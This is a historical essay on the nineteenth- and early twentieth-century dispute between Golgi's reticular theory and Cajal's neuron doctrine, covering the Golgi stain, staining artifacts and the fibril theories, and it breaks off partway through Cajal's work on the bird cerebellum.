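# The neuron doctrine, the reticular theory and staining artifacts

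## Nerve tissue under the microscope before and after 1873

The neuron doctrine is the view that each nerve cell is a separate unit in development, structure and function. The older, rival reticular theory is that nerve cells join in one continuous network. Anatomists argued over the two from the 1870s until the 1950s. In the early decades, much of the evidence on both sides came from a single stain, the black reaction or Golgi method, which the Italian physician Camillo Golgi published in 1873. It fills a few whole nerve cells with silver chromate, turning them black, and leaves their neighbors clear.

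Golgi used this stain to examine brain tissue and concluded that the tissue is a network. Santiago Ramón y Cajal, a Spanish anatomist who first saw the stain in 1887, concluded that the tissue consists of separate cells. In 1906 they shared a Nobel Prize equally "in recognition of their work on the structure of the nervous system" (Nobel Foundation, *Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 1906*), although they disagreed about that structure. It was the first time the prize in medicine had gone to two people (DeCarlos and Borrell, 2007). Other anatomists had suggested pairing them. *How Golgi Shared the 1906 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (Grant, 1999) names four scientists who nominated Golgi that year, three of whom nominated Cajal with him.

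Golgi's and Cajal's Nobel lectures contradict each other. Golgi began *The neuron doctrine* (1906), delivered on 11 December, by saying that he had always opposed the neuron theory, though he granted that it had started from his own work. He thought it was already going out of favor but admitted that most anatomists and physiologists still believed it. The next day, in *The structure and connexions of neurons* (1906), Cajal reported that nerve cells relate to one another "in contiguity but not in continuity", and that he had found no fact to the contrary in twenty-five years of work. He also credited Golgi with showing that the receiving branches of nerve cells are separate. The two men disagreed about the output fibers.

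Two cells are continuous if they share one uninterrupted substance, and contiguous if they only touch or lie close together. Ferreira, Nogueira and DeFelipe (2014), in *The influence of James and Darwin on Cajal and his research*, compare the continuity that many nineteenth-century anatomists pictured to the joined pieces of a tubing system. A fusion of two branches is called an anastomosis, a term common in the old papers. The distinction mattered because it affected how a nerve signal could travel. In a continuous network the signal can flow on, but between cells that only touch, something has to carry it across a boundary. In 1906 Ramón y Cajal could suggest only "a sort of induction or influence from a distance".

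### The parts of a nerve cell

A nerve cell has a body, which holds the nucleus, and two kinds of branches. The dendrites receive signals. The axon is the cell's single output fiber, and it often gives off side branches called collaterals. Wilhelm His proposed the name "dendrite" in 1889 and Albert von Kölliker proposed "axon" in 1896, according to *The Original Histological Slides of Camillo Golgi and His Discoveries* (Bentivoglio, Cotrufo and colleagues, 2019). Older texts call the dendrites protoplasmic processes and the axon the nerve process or axis cylinder.

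In his 1885 monograph, *Sulla fina anatomia degli organi centrali del sistema nervoso* ("On the fine anatomy of the central organs of the nervous system"), Golgi counted from three or four to twenty dendrites on a cell, and always one axon. The cell bodies ranged from about 10 to 200 micrometers (0.01 to 0.2 millimeters) across, so the largest are just visible to the naked eye.

The cell bodies and dendrites lie in the gray matter, which forms the outer layer of the brain and the core of the spinal cord. White matter is mainly axons in fatty sheaths. Both also contain glial cells, which are not nerve cells. Anatomists of the time regarded glia as a kind of connective tissue and had trouble telling them from nerve cells. Many histologists (anatomists who study tissue under the microscope) took the very small granule cells of the cerebellum for connective tissue, but Golgi insisted that they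 were nerve cells. He counted any cell with an axon as a nerve cell, but added that only special stains show the axon clearly enough to apply this test.

### Why the cell theory stopped short of the brain

In 1838 and 1839 Matthias Schleiden and Theodor Schwann proposed the cell theory, which holds that all plant and animal tissues consist of cells, their units of structure and function. Robert Remak and Rudolf Virchow developed the theory over the next twenty years, but Bentivoglio and colleagues point out that nobody clearly applied it to the fine structure of the nervous system. Costandi writes in *The Golgi Stain, circa 1873* that leading histologists still disagreed about that structure more than three decades after Schwann.

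Nerve cells were hard to tell apart partly because of their shape. Their branches taper until they were too thin to follow under the microscope, so anatomists could not see where one cell ended or determine whether it was separate from its neighbors.

Anatomists also had a physiological reason to believe that dendrites fused. In a reflex, a touch on the skin produces a movement without any decision to move, so there must be some path from the sensory fibers to the fibers that drive the muscles, and fused dendrites would supply one. Golgi thought the convenience of this explanation had done harm. He wrote that anatomists had accepted the fusions before anyone looked for them, and then found it easy to see what they expected. Several anatomists published drawings of the fusions, but in his view they had recorded an anastomosis whenever two branches ran toward each other and touched.

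Golgi had a good example in Kölliker, one of the leading anatomists of the century, who examined slides made by some of the same men who had described numerous fusions and found none, though he declined to rule them out altogether. Golgi was not neutral, since he was arguing against other people's networks in order to propose his own. But Kölliker and the other doubters Golgi cites had no stake in his network, and it is hard to attribute to partisanship a disagreement over whether the same slides showed fusions.

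### Carmine, gold and the needle

In 1837 Jan Purkinje drew the large cells of the cerebellum as globules because he could see only their cell bodies. Chromic acid, which hardens tissue, and carmine, a red dye, made somewhat more of the cells visible. Kölliker's 1863 drawings of the same cells, stained with carmine, show the beginnings of branches. *Cajal's debt to Golgi* (Jones, 2010) reproduces them next to Golgi's drawings from 1871 and 1872, which are no better than anyone else's at the time. Golgi's drawings show some branching dendrites, but often just a cell body with protruding stumps.

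Carmine, like most dyes, binds to some chemical component of the tissue, so it colors all the cells in a slice at once. The color fades along the branches. DeFelipe (2025), in *Cajal and the discovery of the Golgi method*, writes that the stain showed only the cell body and the nearest parts of its branches, so a thin axon could not be followed to its end. He also quotes Cajal's recollection that the eye had grown used to an "inextricable network" in sections stained with carmine and hematoxylin, another common dye. The tangled, partly stained fibers therefore looked like a net before anyone had a theory about them.

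The German anatomist Otto Deiters got further than the dyes allowed by taking the tissue apart. He used a needle under the microscope to tease single cells out of ox spinal cord, and drew them as completely as they survived. His book, published in 1865, two years after his death at 29, distinguishes the branching dendrites from a single axon, which he drew as straight and unbranched where it leaves the cell. Golgi reports that Deiters found no case of anastomosis in many hundreds of observations and attributed the published cases to illusion.

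But Deiters's account also allowed for the network. On the sides of many dendrites he saw very fine, fragile threads, each attached by a small triangular swelling, and he could not tell them from the thinnest axons. He took them for a second system of axons arising from the dendrites and suggested that they might account for the links between distant groups of cells.

Joseph von Gerlach, professor of anatomy at Erlangen, built the first full reticular theory in 1871–72. He stained gray matter with carmine in ammonia and with gold chloride, and saw an extremely fine mesh in the cerebral cortex, the cerebellum and the spinal cord. He believed that dendrites divide until their finest twigs fuse with those of other cells, forming a net that gives rise to nerve fibers. In his view, a fiber can begin directly as a cell's axon or indirectly from the net, so each cell has two connections to the rest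 of the system. Bentivoglio and colleagues describe the nervous system in Gerlach's theory as a syncytium, a tissue in which cells have fused and share one membrane and one cytoplasm.

Ferreira and colleagues think anatomists accepted such ideas readily because no observation ruled them out. That seems right, and it also indicates how weak the evidence was. Gerlach's stains resolved the tissue poorly, especially in the thinnest branches, where the fusions had to be. He saw dendrites heading into a mesh and inferred that the mesh was made of them.

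### The black reaction

Golgi had left the University of Pavia in 1872 because he needed money, and had become chief physician at a hospital for the chronically ill in Abbiategrasso, about 30 kilometers away, where he set up a small laboratory in a kitchen. On 16 February 1873 he wrote to his friend Niccolò Manfredi that he had a new reaction that would show the structure of the cortex "even to the blind". He published the method on 2 August 1873 in the *Gazzetta Medica Italiana*, under the title "On the structure of the gray matter of the brain".

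Golgi hardened a block of brain in a 2 to 2.5 percent solution of potassium dichromate for anywhere from one day to fifty or more, then moved it to a 0.5 or 1 percent solution of silver nitrate. The two salts react inside the tissue to form silver chromate, a brownish-red compound that barely dissolves in water. It settles in some of the cells and fills them so densely that they look black. Golgi then cut the block into slices, washed them two or three times in pure alcohol, cleared them in creosote and turpentine, and covered them with a thin layer of resin. He left off the usual glass coverslip because he found that slices under glass turned yellow and became useless within two or three years. His main departure from other anatomists was to use silver nitrate instead of carmine. He had hardened brains in dichromate for years and had already combined it with silver nitrate to study the spaces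 around blood vessels.

The result looked unlike anything carmine had produced. A few cells stood out in solid black against a clear yellow ground, each with its body, its dendrites and at least part of its axon, while the many cells around them stayed invisible. Cajal compared the sight to designs in Chinese ink on transparent Japanese paper. Staining so few cells was the great advantage, since a slice with every cell stained would be entirely black. It also allowed Golgi to cut very thick slices. Bentivoglio and colleagues examined 38 surviving slides from his laboratory and measured two sections at between 150 and 200 micrometers, thick enough to hold much of a cell's branching. They had to refocus constantly to follow a branch down through the slice.

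According to Keener's *The First Neuron Drawings, 1870s*, Golgi published his first drawing from the stain, of a dog's olfactory bulb, in 1875. Within a few years he had established that dendrites end freely, which refuted Gerlach's version of the network, and that axons have collaterals, which nobody had seen before. Later researchers built on both findings. Golgi then concluded that the axon branches form a network of their own, but Cajal, using the same stain, later found free endings there too.

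Few people paid attention to Golgi's stain at first. Jones attributes this more to the difficulty of the method than to disbelief, because most people who tried it could not get it to work. Even Kölliker, who went to Pavia to learn it, failed. Cajal had read about the stain before 1887 but passed it over, since the French handbook he relied on gave it only a few indifferent lines. By the time he took it up, Golgi had mostly turned to studying malaria.

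### Structure or artifact

An artifact is a feature of an image or result that comes from the method rather than from the thing studied. Golgi's slides are full of artifacts because silver chromate settles in stray specks and crusts as well as in cells. Some of his surviving sections of cerebellum are mostly precipitate.

Golgi's own monograph discusses a less obvious artifact. Several German-speaking anatomists had described a narrow gap between the surface of the cerebellum and a thin membrane over it. Jakob Henle reported that the gap was 6 to 10 micrometers wide and contained lymph cells. Golgi argued that the hardening fluid had created it by shrinking the brain away from its covering. When he hardened tissue by methods that cause no shrinkage, he found no gap. When he injected colored liquid into the lymph channels nearby, it ran down alongside the blood vessels and never entered the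 supposed space. This careful work makes it difficult to attribute his later mistake to ignorance of how chemicals affect brain tissue.

Scientists could also mistake a real structure for a staining artifact. In 1898 Golgi described a small net inside nerve cells, now called the Golgi apparatus. *Life and discoveries of Camillo Golgi* (Bentivoglio, 1998) recounts that many scientists considered it an artifact for decades, until electron microscopy confirmed its existence in the mid-1950s.

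For the dispute over nerve cells the danger ran both ways. A black line that stops might be the end of a branch, or only the place where the silver gave out. Two black lines that merge might be one fused fiber, or two fibers that cross at slightly different depths in a thick slice. An anatomist could read either image in favor of either theory, and for some eighty years they did. These are the main dates, most of them from Bentivoglio and colleagues and DeFelipe:

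- **1871–72:** Gerlach proposes that dendrites fuse into a network.
- **1873:** Golgi publishes the black reaction.
- **1885:** Golgi's monograph appears, with free dendrites and a network of axon branches.
- **1886–87:** Wilhelm His, August Forel and Fridtjof Nansen each argue that nerve cells are separate.
- **1887:** The psychiatrist Luis Simarro shows Cajal a slide stained by Golgi's method, in Madrid.
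- **1888:** Cajal reports from the cerebellum of birds that axons, like dendrites, end freely.
- **1891:** Wilhelm Waldeyer sums up the case for separate cells and gives the neuron its name.
- **1897:** Charles Sherrington introduces the word "synapse" for the junction at which one nerve cell acts on another.
- **1906:** Golgi and Cajal share the Nobel Prize.
- **1950s:** Electron microscopists find a gap of about 10 to 20 nanometers (millionths of a millimeter) between the two cells at a synapse.

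## The case for a continuous nerve network

Golgi had refuted Gerlach's version of the network, in which dendrites fused into a net. Bock (2013), in *Cajal, Golgi, Nansen, Schafer and the Neuron Doctrine*, counts Gerlach among the most influential anatomists of his day and writes that he lent his credibility to the reticular theory for twenty years. In his Nobel lecture, Golgi took credit for ending Gerlach's view and for denying "the constant presence of direct anastomoses" between dendrites. The word "constant" allowed for occasional fusions, but a net that carries signals through the whole brain can't depend on those, so any such net had to consist of axons.

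### The diffuse nerve network

Golgi classified nerve cells by what happens to the axon. In a type I cell, the axon gives off side branches but remains recognizable as one fiber, and it usually becomes the core of a myelinated (fatty-sheathed) fiber. Type I cells include the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum and the spinal cord cells whose axons run to the muscles. In a type II cell, the axon divides repeatedly until no branch is the main one and the axon, in Golgi's phrase, "loses its individuality". Golgi followed such axons in the spinal cord and in the granular layer of the cerebellum, and could find no limit to the area over which they spread.

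Golgi gave the two cell types plain numbers because he wanted to leave their function open. Critics still accused him of calling type I cells motor and type II cells sensory without noticing that the two are mixed together everywhere. Golgi replied that he had pointed out the mixture himself, and that it made the question hard. He had therefore turned to fibers whose function nobody doubted. Each motor fiber in the front roots of the spinal cord leads back to the axon of a cell, with only a few side branches. The sensory fibers in the back roots enter the gray matter, soon divide, and disappear among the finest threads. He concluded that cells directly linked to the front roots are motor and that similar cells elsewhere probably are too. He offered the idea that type II cells are sensory only as "a simple hypothesis".

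The diffuse nerve network is the web that the fine branches of all these axons form in the gray matter. Golgi named four sources for it:

1. side branches from the axons of type I cells;
2. the axons of type II cells, which break up into it entirely;
3. side branches from the nerve fibers that connect directly with type I cells;
4. many other nerve fibers that divide, as the axons of type II cells do, until only extremely thin filaments remain.

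Golgi described a nerve network to which dendrites contribute nothing. He reported it in the spinal cord, cerebellum and cerebral cortex, with differences in detail between regions, and called it a nerve organ. He mentioned Nansen, who had worked on lower animals and thought that nervous activity belonged more to the network of fibrils than to the cells, but he dropped the subject because there were too few data.

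Golgi also insisted that the network was an anatomical fact, not a hypothesis. This is the weakest part of his case, because he had observed only that he could not find where the branches of a type II axon ended. He inferred from this that the branches merge into a common web. *How Camillo Golgi became "the Golgi"* (Mazzarello, Garbarino and Calligaro, 2009) calls the network illusory and attributes it to axons of different cells that overlap and interlock in the microscopic image.

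Golgi relied most on the example of the dentate gyrus, a narrow strip of cortex in the hippocampus. Its small nerve cells form a layer, and each sends dendrites toward the surface and a single thin axon from the opposite end. In most of the cells, the axon soon splits into very fine filaments. Fibers from the neighboring white matter approach in a bundle from the other side and also split, and their branches interlace with those of the axons in a zone between the cells and the bundle. Ordinary stains show this zone as a field of fine dots, which older anatomists called *Punktsubstanz*, or dotted substance. Golgi reasoned that no incoming fiber connects exclusively to any one cell, because every connection passes through the shared zone, and that the whole gyrus must therefore act as a group.

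The reasoning works only if the filaments actually merge in that zone. The same drawing would also fit a very large number of individual connections, with each filament ending at a particular cell.

Golgi and Ramón y Cajal disagreed about where one set of fibers in the cerebellum goes. Ramón y Cajal's theory of dynamic polarization holds that signals enter a nerve cell through its dendrites and body and leave through its axon. According to Golgi, the theory started from some small cells in the outer layer of the cerebellum, whose axon branches were supposed to end on the bodies of the Purkinje cells. Golgi said he had checked and found that the branches only run past the Purkinje cells and continue, dividing endlessly, into the network in the layer below. He showed the audience a picture of this that he called an exact reproduction, though his drawings of the cerebellum had changed over the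 years.

### Continuity without fusion

Golgi's position was looser than the belief in fused nerve cells that short accounts of the dispute often attribute to him. He reported that some fibers in the spinal cord join in a real, closed lattice, but added that fusion was not needed to explain how distant groups of cells affect one another. The filaments of the network have no insulating myelin, run side by side or very close together, and touch often. He thought such contacts "more than sufficient for an impulse to be transmitted in any direction". He also adopted a remark by Forel, an early advocate of separate cells, who saw less and less reason to treat unbroken connection as a requirement for nerve transmission. Mazzarello (2002), in *Camillo Golgi*, accordingly describes a network in which axons connect "through direct fusion or intimate contact".

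This brings Golgi's view closer to Ramón y Cajal's than either man readily acknowledged, since both allowed signals to cross between fibers that only touch. They still disagreed about where signals cross and in which direction. Ramón y Cajal thought they passed one way, at definite places, from the axon of one cell to the dendrites or body of another. Golgi thought they spread among the fine axon branches wherever these came close.

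Golgi argued that contact is enough, but then concluded that the network "proves the anatomical and functional continuity between nerve cells". Contact would establish functional continuity at most. Anatomical continuity required fusions, which he had just called unnecessary, and his only example of fusion was the lattice in the spinal cord.

Golgi's concern was functional continuity. As early as 1885, in a passage Mazzarello quotes, he wrote that the histological evidence pointed to "the simultaneous actions of large groups of cells" in most of the central nervous system. In Stockholm he repeated that nerve cells act together and that whole bundles of fibers carry their combined effect to the muscles and other organs. He said he would not give up the idea that the nervous system acts as a unit, even if it brought him close to old conceptions.

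The idea of a continuous network has some merit. Mazzarello writes in *Nets without nodes and vice versa* (2006), a conference paper, that Golgi's model is probably the first in the history of science to explain a complex function by a net of relations. Ramón y Cajal's writings, by contrast, contain almost no notion of the net as a working unit. Mazzarello thinks that a theory of the brain needs both a net and specific nodes, the synapses, and that each man defended one and excluded the other. I think that is generous to Golgi's net, which lacked selectivity. If impulses can pass in any direction between any fibers that touch, that explains why the brain works as a whole, but it doesn't easily explain why a pinprick in the finger moves the arm and not the leg.

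### Golgi's objections to the neuron doctrine

Golgi started from Waldeyer's summary of the doctrine and answered its claims about development, structure and function in turn. He complained that many people now used "neuron" as a synonym for "nerve cell". Nobody disputed that a cell and its axon are continuous, so if the word meant only that, the doctrine would be true by definition.

The embryological claim that each neuron comes from a single embryonic cell rested mainly on the work of Wilhelm His, who had found separate young nerve cells in human embryos. Golgi pointed out that His had used ordinary stains. With the black reaction, a chick embryo shows surprisingly complex structures from the fourth day of incubation, and an anatomist can already follow an axon from its cell to the primitive muscle. Golgi concluded that anatomists thought the young cells were independent only because they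 could not prove closer connections. He compared them to the cells in a layer of the skin, which had been thought independent until better methods revealed bundles of fibrils running between them. Even if nerve cells did start out separate, they might join later.

Golgi was right that failing to see a connection does not prove there is none, especially with a weak method. But the same rule applies to his argument for a nerve network, because he had failed to see where the axons of type II cells end and took this as a sign that they do not end separately.

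Golgi did not use every argument that would have helped him. Several researchers claimed that a nerve cell forms from many cells, or that chains of cells produce nerve fibers. Either claim, if true, would have refuted the embryological argument for the neuron doctrine. Golgi found the evidence for a many-celled origin inconclusive, and he cited work on nerve regeneration by Aldo Perroncito, from his own laboratory, against the idea that chains of cells produce fibers. He maintained only that none of this proved that each fiber belongs to one cell.

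Golgi conceded that his own stain had made the anatomical claim attractive. Anyone who follows the branches of a black-stained cell a long way without meeting an anastomosis, and finds a single axon, will easily think of the cell as a self-contained unit. As counterevidence he cited the network into which the axon branches disappear.

The physiological claim drew on evidence from damaged nerves. By Waller's law, a fiber cut off from its cell body degenerates. Rosenthal (1901), in *Der gegenwärtige Stand der Neuronlehre* ("The present state of the neuron theory"), adds that along the known pathways the degeneration does not at first reach the next neuron. Golgi called this proof "completely worthless". He attributed the degeneration to a general effect on whole territories of the nervous system, and did not think it ruled out close connections through the network.

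This is a poor reply, because it does not explain why the damage should stop where the doctrine puts a boundary. The psychiatrist Alfred Hoche had tried to explain this in 1899. According to Rosenthal, Hoche thought a network could account for the facts if each cell nourished exactly the stretch of fibers that worked together as one path. That is possible, but Hoche admitted that a single unit for both nourishment and function would be simpler.

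Golgi also objected that dynamic polarization could not be tested directly by physiological experiment. He had a point about single fibers, since a nerve outside the brain and spinal cord conducts in both directions. But conduction between the sensory and motor roots of the spinal cord goes only one way, as the physiologist Max Verworn had pointed out in a lecture in 1900. Stimulating a sensory root produces an electrical change in a neighboring motor root, but stimulating the motor root produces none in the sensory root. A defender of networks could answer that the network passes signals only one way. Golgi, however, had committed himself to transmission in any direction, and he did not mention the experiment in his own lecture.

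Golgi's last physiological argument concerned localization, the idea that particular areas of the brain have particular functions. Sharply bounded areas might have indirectly supported the independent neuron, but Golgi denied that the boundaries were sharp. He noted that one area can compensate for another, and that a single fiber, through its side branches, may connect with countless cells in widely separated regions. He accepted only "territories" that receive most of the fibers from a given source and shade into their neighbors. In his view, a center's specific function comes from the organ at the far end of its fibers, such as a sense organ, and not from the arrangement of the center itself. The side branches, which Golgi had discovered, were real, but they show that one cell can reach many others, not that many cells act as one.

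### Dendrites as feeding organs

If the axon branches communicate, dendrites need some other purpose. Golgi suggested that they feed the cell. He had seen the dendrites of some cells reach the outer edge of the brain's folds. A few went further, into the membranes that cover the brain, and ended in a pear-shaped or round swelling or in a small plate attached to the wall of a blood vessel. This was especially clear in the cerebellum of young birds. He asked how such branches could serve only to receive nerve impulses.

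Cells without dendrites supplied a second line of evidence. Most of the giant nerve cells of the anglerfish *Lophius piscatorius* have no dendrites, and blood vessels push into the bodies of these cells, almost to the nucleus. Certain midbrain cells also lack dendrites in the adult, and a mesh of capillaries encloses each of them. A cell without dendrites seemed to need another way to get its blood supply.

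Studies of disease supported the same view. In a patient with chorea, a disorder of involuntary movements, Golgi found calcium deposits in the Purkinje cells, more often in the smallest outer branches of the dendrites than in the thick branches, the cell body or the axon. He thought the damage had begun at the tips and moved inward. Monti, another Italian, studied the effects of blocking small vessels in the brain. He found that the first cells affected shriveled from the ends of their dendrites, and only in the dendrites that pointed toward the blocked vessel.

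Monti's experiment is the best of this evidence because it interfered with the blood supply rather than just describing it. But a thin branch close to a blocked vessel would probably starve first whatever its normal function was. Golgi himself did not say that dendrites only feed the cell. He said they may share in the cell body's nervous function because they consist of the same substance. He was less patient with colleagues who gave an important role to the spines, the tiny outgrowths on dendrites, because he had seen similar outgrowths on axons and glial cells.

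### Neurofibrils as continuous wires

In the late 1890s the idea of continuity gained new supporters, who used different stains and studied neurofibrils, fine threads inside the cell. Some supporters believed these threads ran from one cell into the next. Schröder's 1899 collective review covered the main papers by Stephan Apáthy, Albrecht Bethe and Franz Nissl.

Apáthy, a Hungarian zoologist at Kolozsvár (now Cluj-Napoca, Romania), studied leeches and earthworms using several stains, chiefly one with gold. In *Bemerkungen zu Garbowski's Darstellung meiner Lehre von den leitenden Nervenelementen* (Apáthy, 1898), a reply to a reviewer, he described the fibrils as uninterrupted wires that run from the outer parts of the body to the nerve centers, where they enter the nerve cells, form a lattice inside them and come out again. He put the thickness of the finest fibrils at 0.05 micrometers, well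 below what a light microscope can resolve. He found no free endings in the cells or in the neuropil, the tangle of fibers at the center of an invertebrate's ganglion. He assumed that the fibrils join in loops in the muscles and skin but, according to Rosenthal, admitted that he could not strictly prove it.

Apáthy compared the whole system to the blood vessels, which begin in many places and grow together. He supposed that a current flows through it constantly and that changes in its strength set off the body's different functions. He conceded that no physiological experiment had yet shown that the fibrils conduct, but he thought the anatomy was so clear that he doubted anyone needed one. His detailed evidence covered only the worms. He said he had found the same arrangement in vertebrates, but left the details for a second installment.

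Bethe, a German physiologist at Strasbourg, used stains that required a mordant, a chemical that binds dye to tissue, to show fibrils in crabs and several vertebrates, including humans. In most vertebrate nerve cells, he saw the fibrils pass straight through the cell body without joining, with some running from each branch into every other. Some crossed from one dendrite to another without entering the cell body. This arrangement differed from the lattices Apáthy had described, though Bethe later found similar lattices in a few places, including the spinal ganglia and the electric lobe of the torpedo ray.

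He also looked at the nodes of Ranvier, the constrictions at regular intervals along a myelinated fiber. The fibrils ran through the constriction, while the substance around them appeared to stop on either side. Rosenthal found this observation convincing. Apáthy and Bethe argued from it that the fibrils must carry the nerve signal because nothing else in the fiber is continuous. Verworn found their argument tempting but doubted the premise, since nobody had yet demonstrated a continuous net of fibrils in a vertebrate.

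Bethe proposed that the missing link was a lattice surrounding the bodies and dendrites of many vertebrate nerve cells. Golgi had described this lattice, and Bethe named it the Golgi net. He claimed that axon branches run into it from outside and that fibrils continue through it into the cell. He had good preparations of the lattice, but Rosenthal notes that he relied partly on general plausibility and partly on rare, lucky sections as evidence for the connections.

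Bethe's most striking evidence came from an operation on a shore crab, described in *Die anatomischen Elemente des Nervensystems und ihre physiologische Bedeutung* (Bethe, 1898). He isolated the part of the brain that receives the antennal nerve. In crabs the nerve cell bodies form a coat around the neuropil, and Bethe peeled this coat off, then checked under the microscope that he had removed all of it. The antenna kept its posture and still moved when he touched it. Weak stimuli that had no effect singly still produced a movement when repeated. These responses began to fade on the second day and were gone by the third or fourth. Bethe concluded that the cell bodies only nourish the neuropil, and that the reflex takes place in the fibrils.

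Verworn objected that Bethe had removed only the parts of the cells that contain the nucleus. The dendrites left in the neuropil were living cell substance, which can keep reacting for a while without a nucleus, as fragments of single-celled organisms do. Bethe accepted this description but not the conclusion. Rosenthal did not expect the argument to end, because Bethe assumed that fibrils conduct, Verworn assumed that all protoplasm does, and each wanted the other to prove his assumption. On either reading, the experiment shows that a reflex can survive for a day or so without the cell bodies, but not that the fibrils run from cell to cell.

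Hans Held, a German anatomist, argued that nerve cells join at the ends of their axons. Using his own staining procedure, he found that the endings lie free against the next cell in young animals and fuse with it later. Apáthy rejected this and declared that the structures Held had seen around the cells were a lattice of glia. By 1907 Held had turned to the terminal boutons, the small swellings at the ends of axon branches, and looked for links between them and the inside of the next cell. In an article that year, translated in *The Renaissance of the Neuron Doctrine* (Partsalis, Blazquez and Triarhou, 2013), Ramón y Cajal complained that this idea came from misreading preparations made with his own silver stain.

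Nissl, a German psychiatrist, proposed that a "central gray" lay between the cells, but he had little evidence for it. The stain that made him famous colors granules in the cell body, and Rosenthal thought these granules useless as evidence for or against the neuron doctrine. In 1903 Nissl published a book on the relation between cell, fiber and "gray", *Die Neuronenlehre und ihre Anhänger* ("The neuron theory and its adherents"). Golgi complained that Nissl could define the central gray only as everything between the cells and the ends of the myelinated fibers, and that he denied Golgi's network without first putting himself in a position to check it. The biographical entry *Nissl, Franz* on Encyclopedia.com presents the gray network as an example of the errors that come from relying on one technique.

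### Why Golgi turned down the help

These claims impressed even people who had not proposed a network themselves. Hoche concluded in 1899 that nobody could still regard the neuron as an anatomical unit in the adult, though he kept it as a unit of development, nourishment and function. According to Rosenthal, Hoche also noticed that what anatomists found depended on the stain they used. Silver stains showed free endings, fibril stains showed continuity everywhere, and Held's procedure showed free endings in the young and fusion in adults.

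Golgi granted that Apáthy's fibrils, which passed from cell to cell, would destroy the neuron theory and confirm a diffuse network if they were found generally. But he declined to use them as evidence, because Apáthy had worked on invertebrates, particularly worms, and Golgi saw nothing in the work that justified applying the results to vertebrates. His caution was sensible, and it still is now that biologists know of fused nerve nets in a few invertebrates. Bethe and the Italian Arturo Donaggio had found fibrils in vertebrates, but these did not settle the matter for Golgi. He doubted that they were the same structures as Apáthy's, or that all of them were nervous in nature. He quoted another anatomist, Jäderholm, who regarded the nets inside cells as artifacts, produced when fibrils stick together or when the cell fluid clots into a mesh and takes up the stain. Jäderholm thought this happened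 most often with Donaggio's method and very rarely with Bethe's.

Golgi was equally firm about the net he discovered, which bears his name. He held that it was a sheath around the cell, perhaps connected with glia, and had nothing in common with the diffuse nerve network. He therefore rejected Bethe's use of the net.

Ramón y Cajal used these disagreements against his opponents. He counted six or eight contradictory hypotheses among them and noted that Golgi's network bore no resemblance to those of Nissl, Bethe and Apáthy. He was a partisan, and when he summarized the fibril theory he described threads that never branch or join, which fits Bethe's early work much better than Apáthy's. But he was right that the networks did not support one another. Evidence for one was little evidence for the others, because Golgi's ran between axon branches outside the cells, Apáthy's ran through the cells,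 and Held's began where an axon ending met a cell body.

He had also examined Bethe's original slides, which Bethe lent him. In the translation by Partsalis and colleagues, he wrote that the stain had left the true axon endings invisible or nearly so, and that with better lenses he could see the surface net lying over the fibrils of the cell body but never joining them.

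## The case for separate nerve cells

Golgi's network depended on axon branches whose ends he could not find. Cajal's case for separate cells began when he found some of them.

In 1887 Cajal, then a professor in Valencia, went to Madrid to sit on a committee that examined candidates for chairs of anatomy. There he visited Luis Simarro, who had used Golgi's stain in Paris and now had a laboratory in his house. Simarro showed him sections of brain in which the stain had worked, and impressed on him the importance of Golgi's monograph. Cajal tried the method as soon as he got home. De Carlos and Borrell (2007), in *A historical reflection of the contributions of Cajal and Golgi*, date the discoveries behind his neuron doctrine to the years 1888 to 1891.

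### Changing the stain

Sotelo (2010), in *Camillo Golgi and Santigo Ramon y Cajal*, calls the black reaction extremely capricious, and Cajal worked hard to make it dependable. He added osmium to the dichromate bath and adjusted the soaking time to the animal, its age and the part of the brain. In the version De Carlos and Borrell describe, a block 4 to 5 millimeters thick soaks in dichromate and osmium for one to seven days, whereas Golgi's hardening could take weeks. The block then spends a day or two in silver nitrate.

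Cajal's most useful chemical change was repeated impregnation, which meant putting the same block through both baths a second time, and sometimes a third. A single pass might color very few cells or only partly fill their branches. Another pass could deposit silver chromate where the earlier one had not.

Cajal also studied embryos and very young animals. Myelin, which forms around many axons as an animal matures, keeps the silver out. In an adult, the stain may therefore blacken the first stretch of an axon and stop where the sheath starts, which can look just like a real ending. In an embryo, the sheath has not yet formed, so the silver can reach the tips. Young axons are also shorter, so the knife cuts off fewer of them, and they have fewer branches, which makes them easier to trace. Cajal compared this to studying a young wood instead of a full-grown forest. His biographer Ehrlich, in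 *The Father of Modern Neuroscience Discovered the Basic Unit*, describes him incubating eggs, opening them after a few days and slicing the soft tissue by hand with a razor, because the clamp of a slicing machine would have crushed it.

Thick sections help for a similar reason, since an anatomist can't follow a branch once it leaves the slice. The biographical entry *Ramón Y Cajal, Santiago* on Encyclopedia.com mentions thick sections of embryonic tissue as part of his solution. They were thick by ordinary standards, but probably not by Golgi's. Accounts of Cajal's sections differ. Ehrlich writes that those he cut by hand were often only 15 to 20 micrometers thick, while De Carlos and Borrell give 100 to 250 micrometers for the method as anatomists practice it today. Jones attributes Cajal's early success to repeated impregnation, the use of small and immature brains and, just as much, his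 choice of regions to study.

Critics could object to the use of young tissue. If axons grow toward their targets separately and fuse with them later, as Held came to believe, an anatomist looking at embryos will see free endings on cells that eventually join. Cajal therefore needed to show the same endings in adults. His first published figure from the stain already showed the cerebellum of a hen, and DeFelipe reproduces a photograph of one of Cajal's slides from an adult bird, with a basket ending visible beside a Purkinje cell. In adult mammals, Cajal relied more on stains he took up later.

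### The bird cerebellum

The cerebellum has only a few types of nerve cell, arranged in layers, and it is fairly clear where signals enter and leave. The outermost layer, the molecular layer, contains small star-shaped cells and a great many fine fibers. The bodies of the Purkinje cells are just below it. Each Purkinje cell sends a flat, richly branched tree of dendrites up into the molecular layer and a single axon down. The next layer, the granular layer, is full of tiny granule cells, and the white matter is beneath it.

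In his first paper of 1888 Cajal followed the axons of some of the star-shaped cells, which anatomists now call basket cells. Each axon runs through the molecular layer and turns down toward the Purkinje cells. There its branches thicken, divide and wrap around the cell bodies, forming a basket that often narrows to a brush-like point underneath. (The same paper described the dendritic spines, which Golgi dismissed as artifacts.)

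Golgi had classed these cells as type II because he thought their axons broke up into a plexus in the granular layer, which gave rise to other axons that ran to the white matter. Cajal saw the axon branches stop at the Purkinje cells. Jones points out that this changed the route a signal had to take. If basket cells end on Purkinje cells, their activity can reach the white matter only by passing to the Purkinje cells and then along the Purkinje cells' own axons.

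Cajal found endings for both kinds of fiber that enter the cerebellum from elsewhere. De Carlos and Borrell date these discoveries to 1888, and Jones dates them to 1889.

A climbing fiber crosses the granular layer, runs up along the body of a Purkinje cell, and winds around the trunk and main branches of its dendrites. Cajal compared it to ivy on a tree. Each Purkinje cell has just one climbing fiber, so the whole ending serves a single cell.

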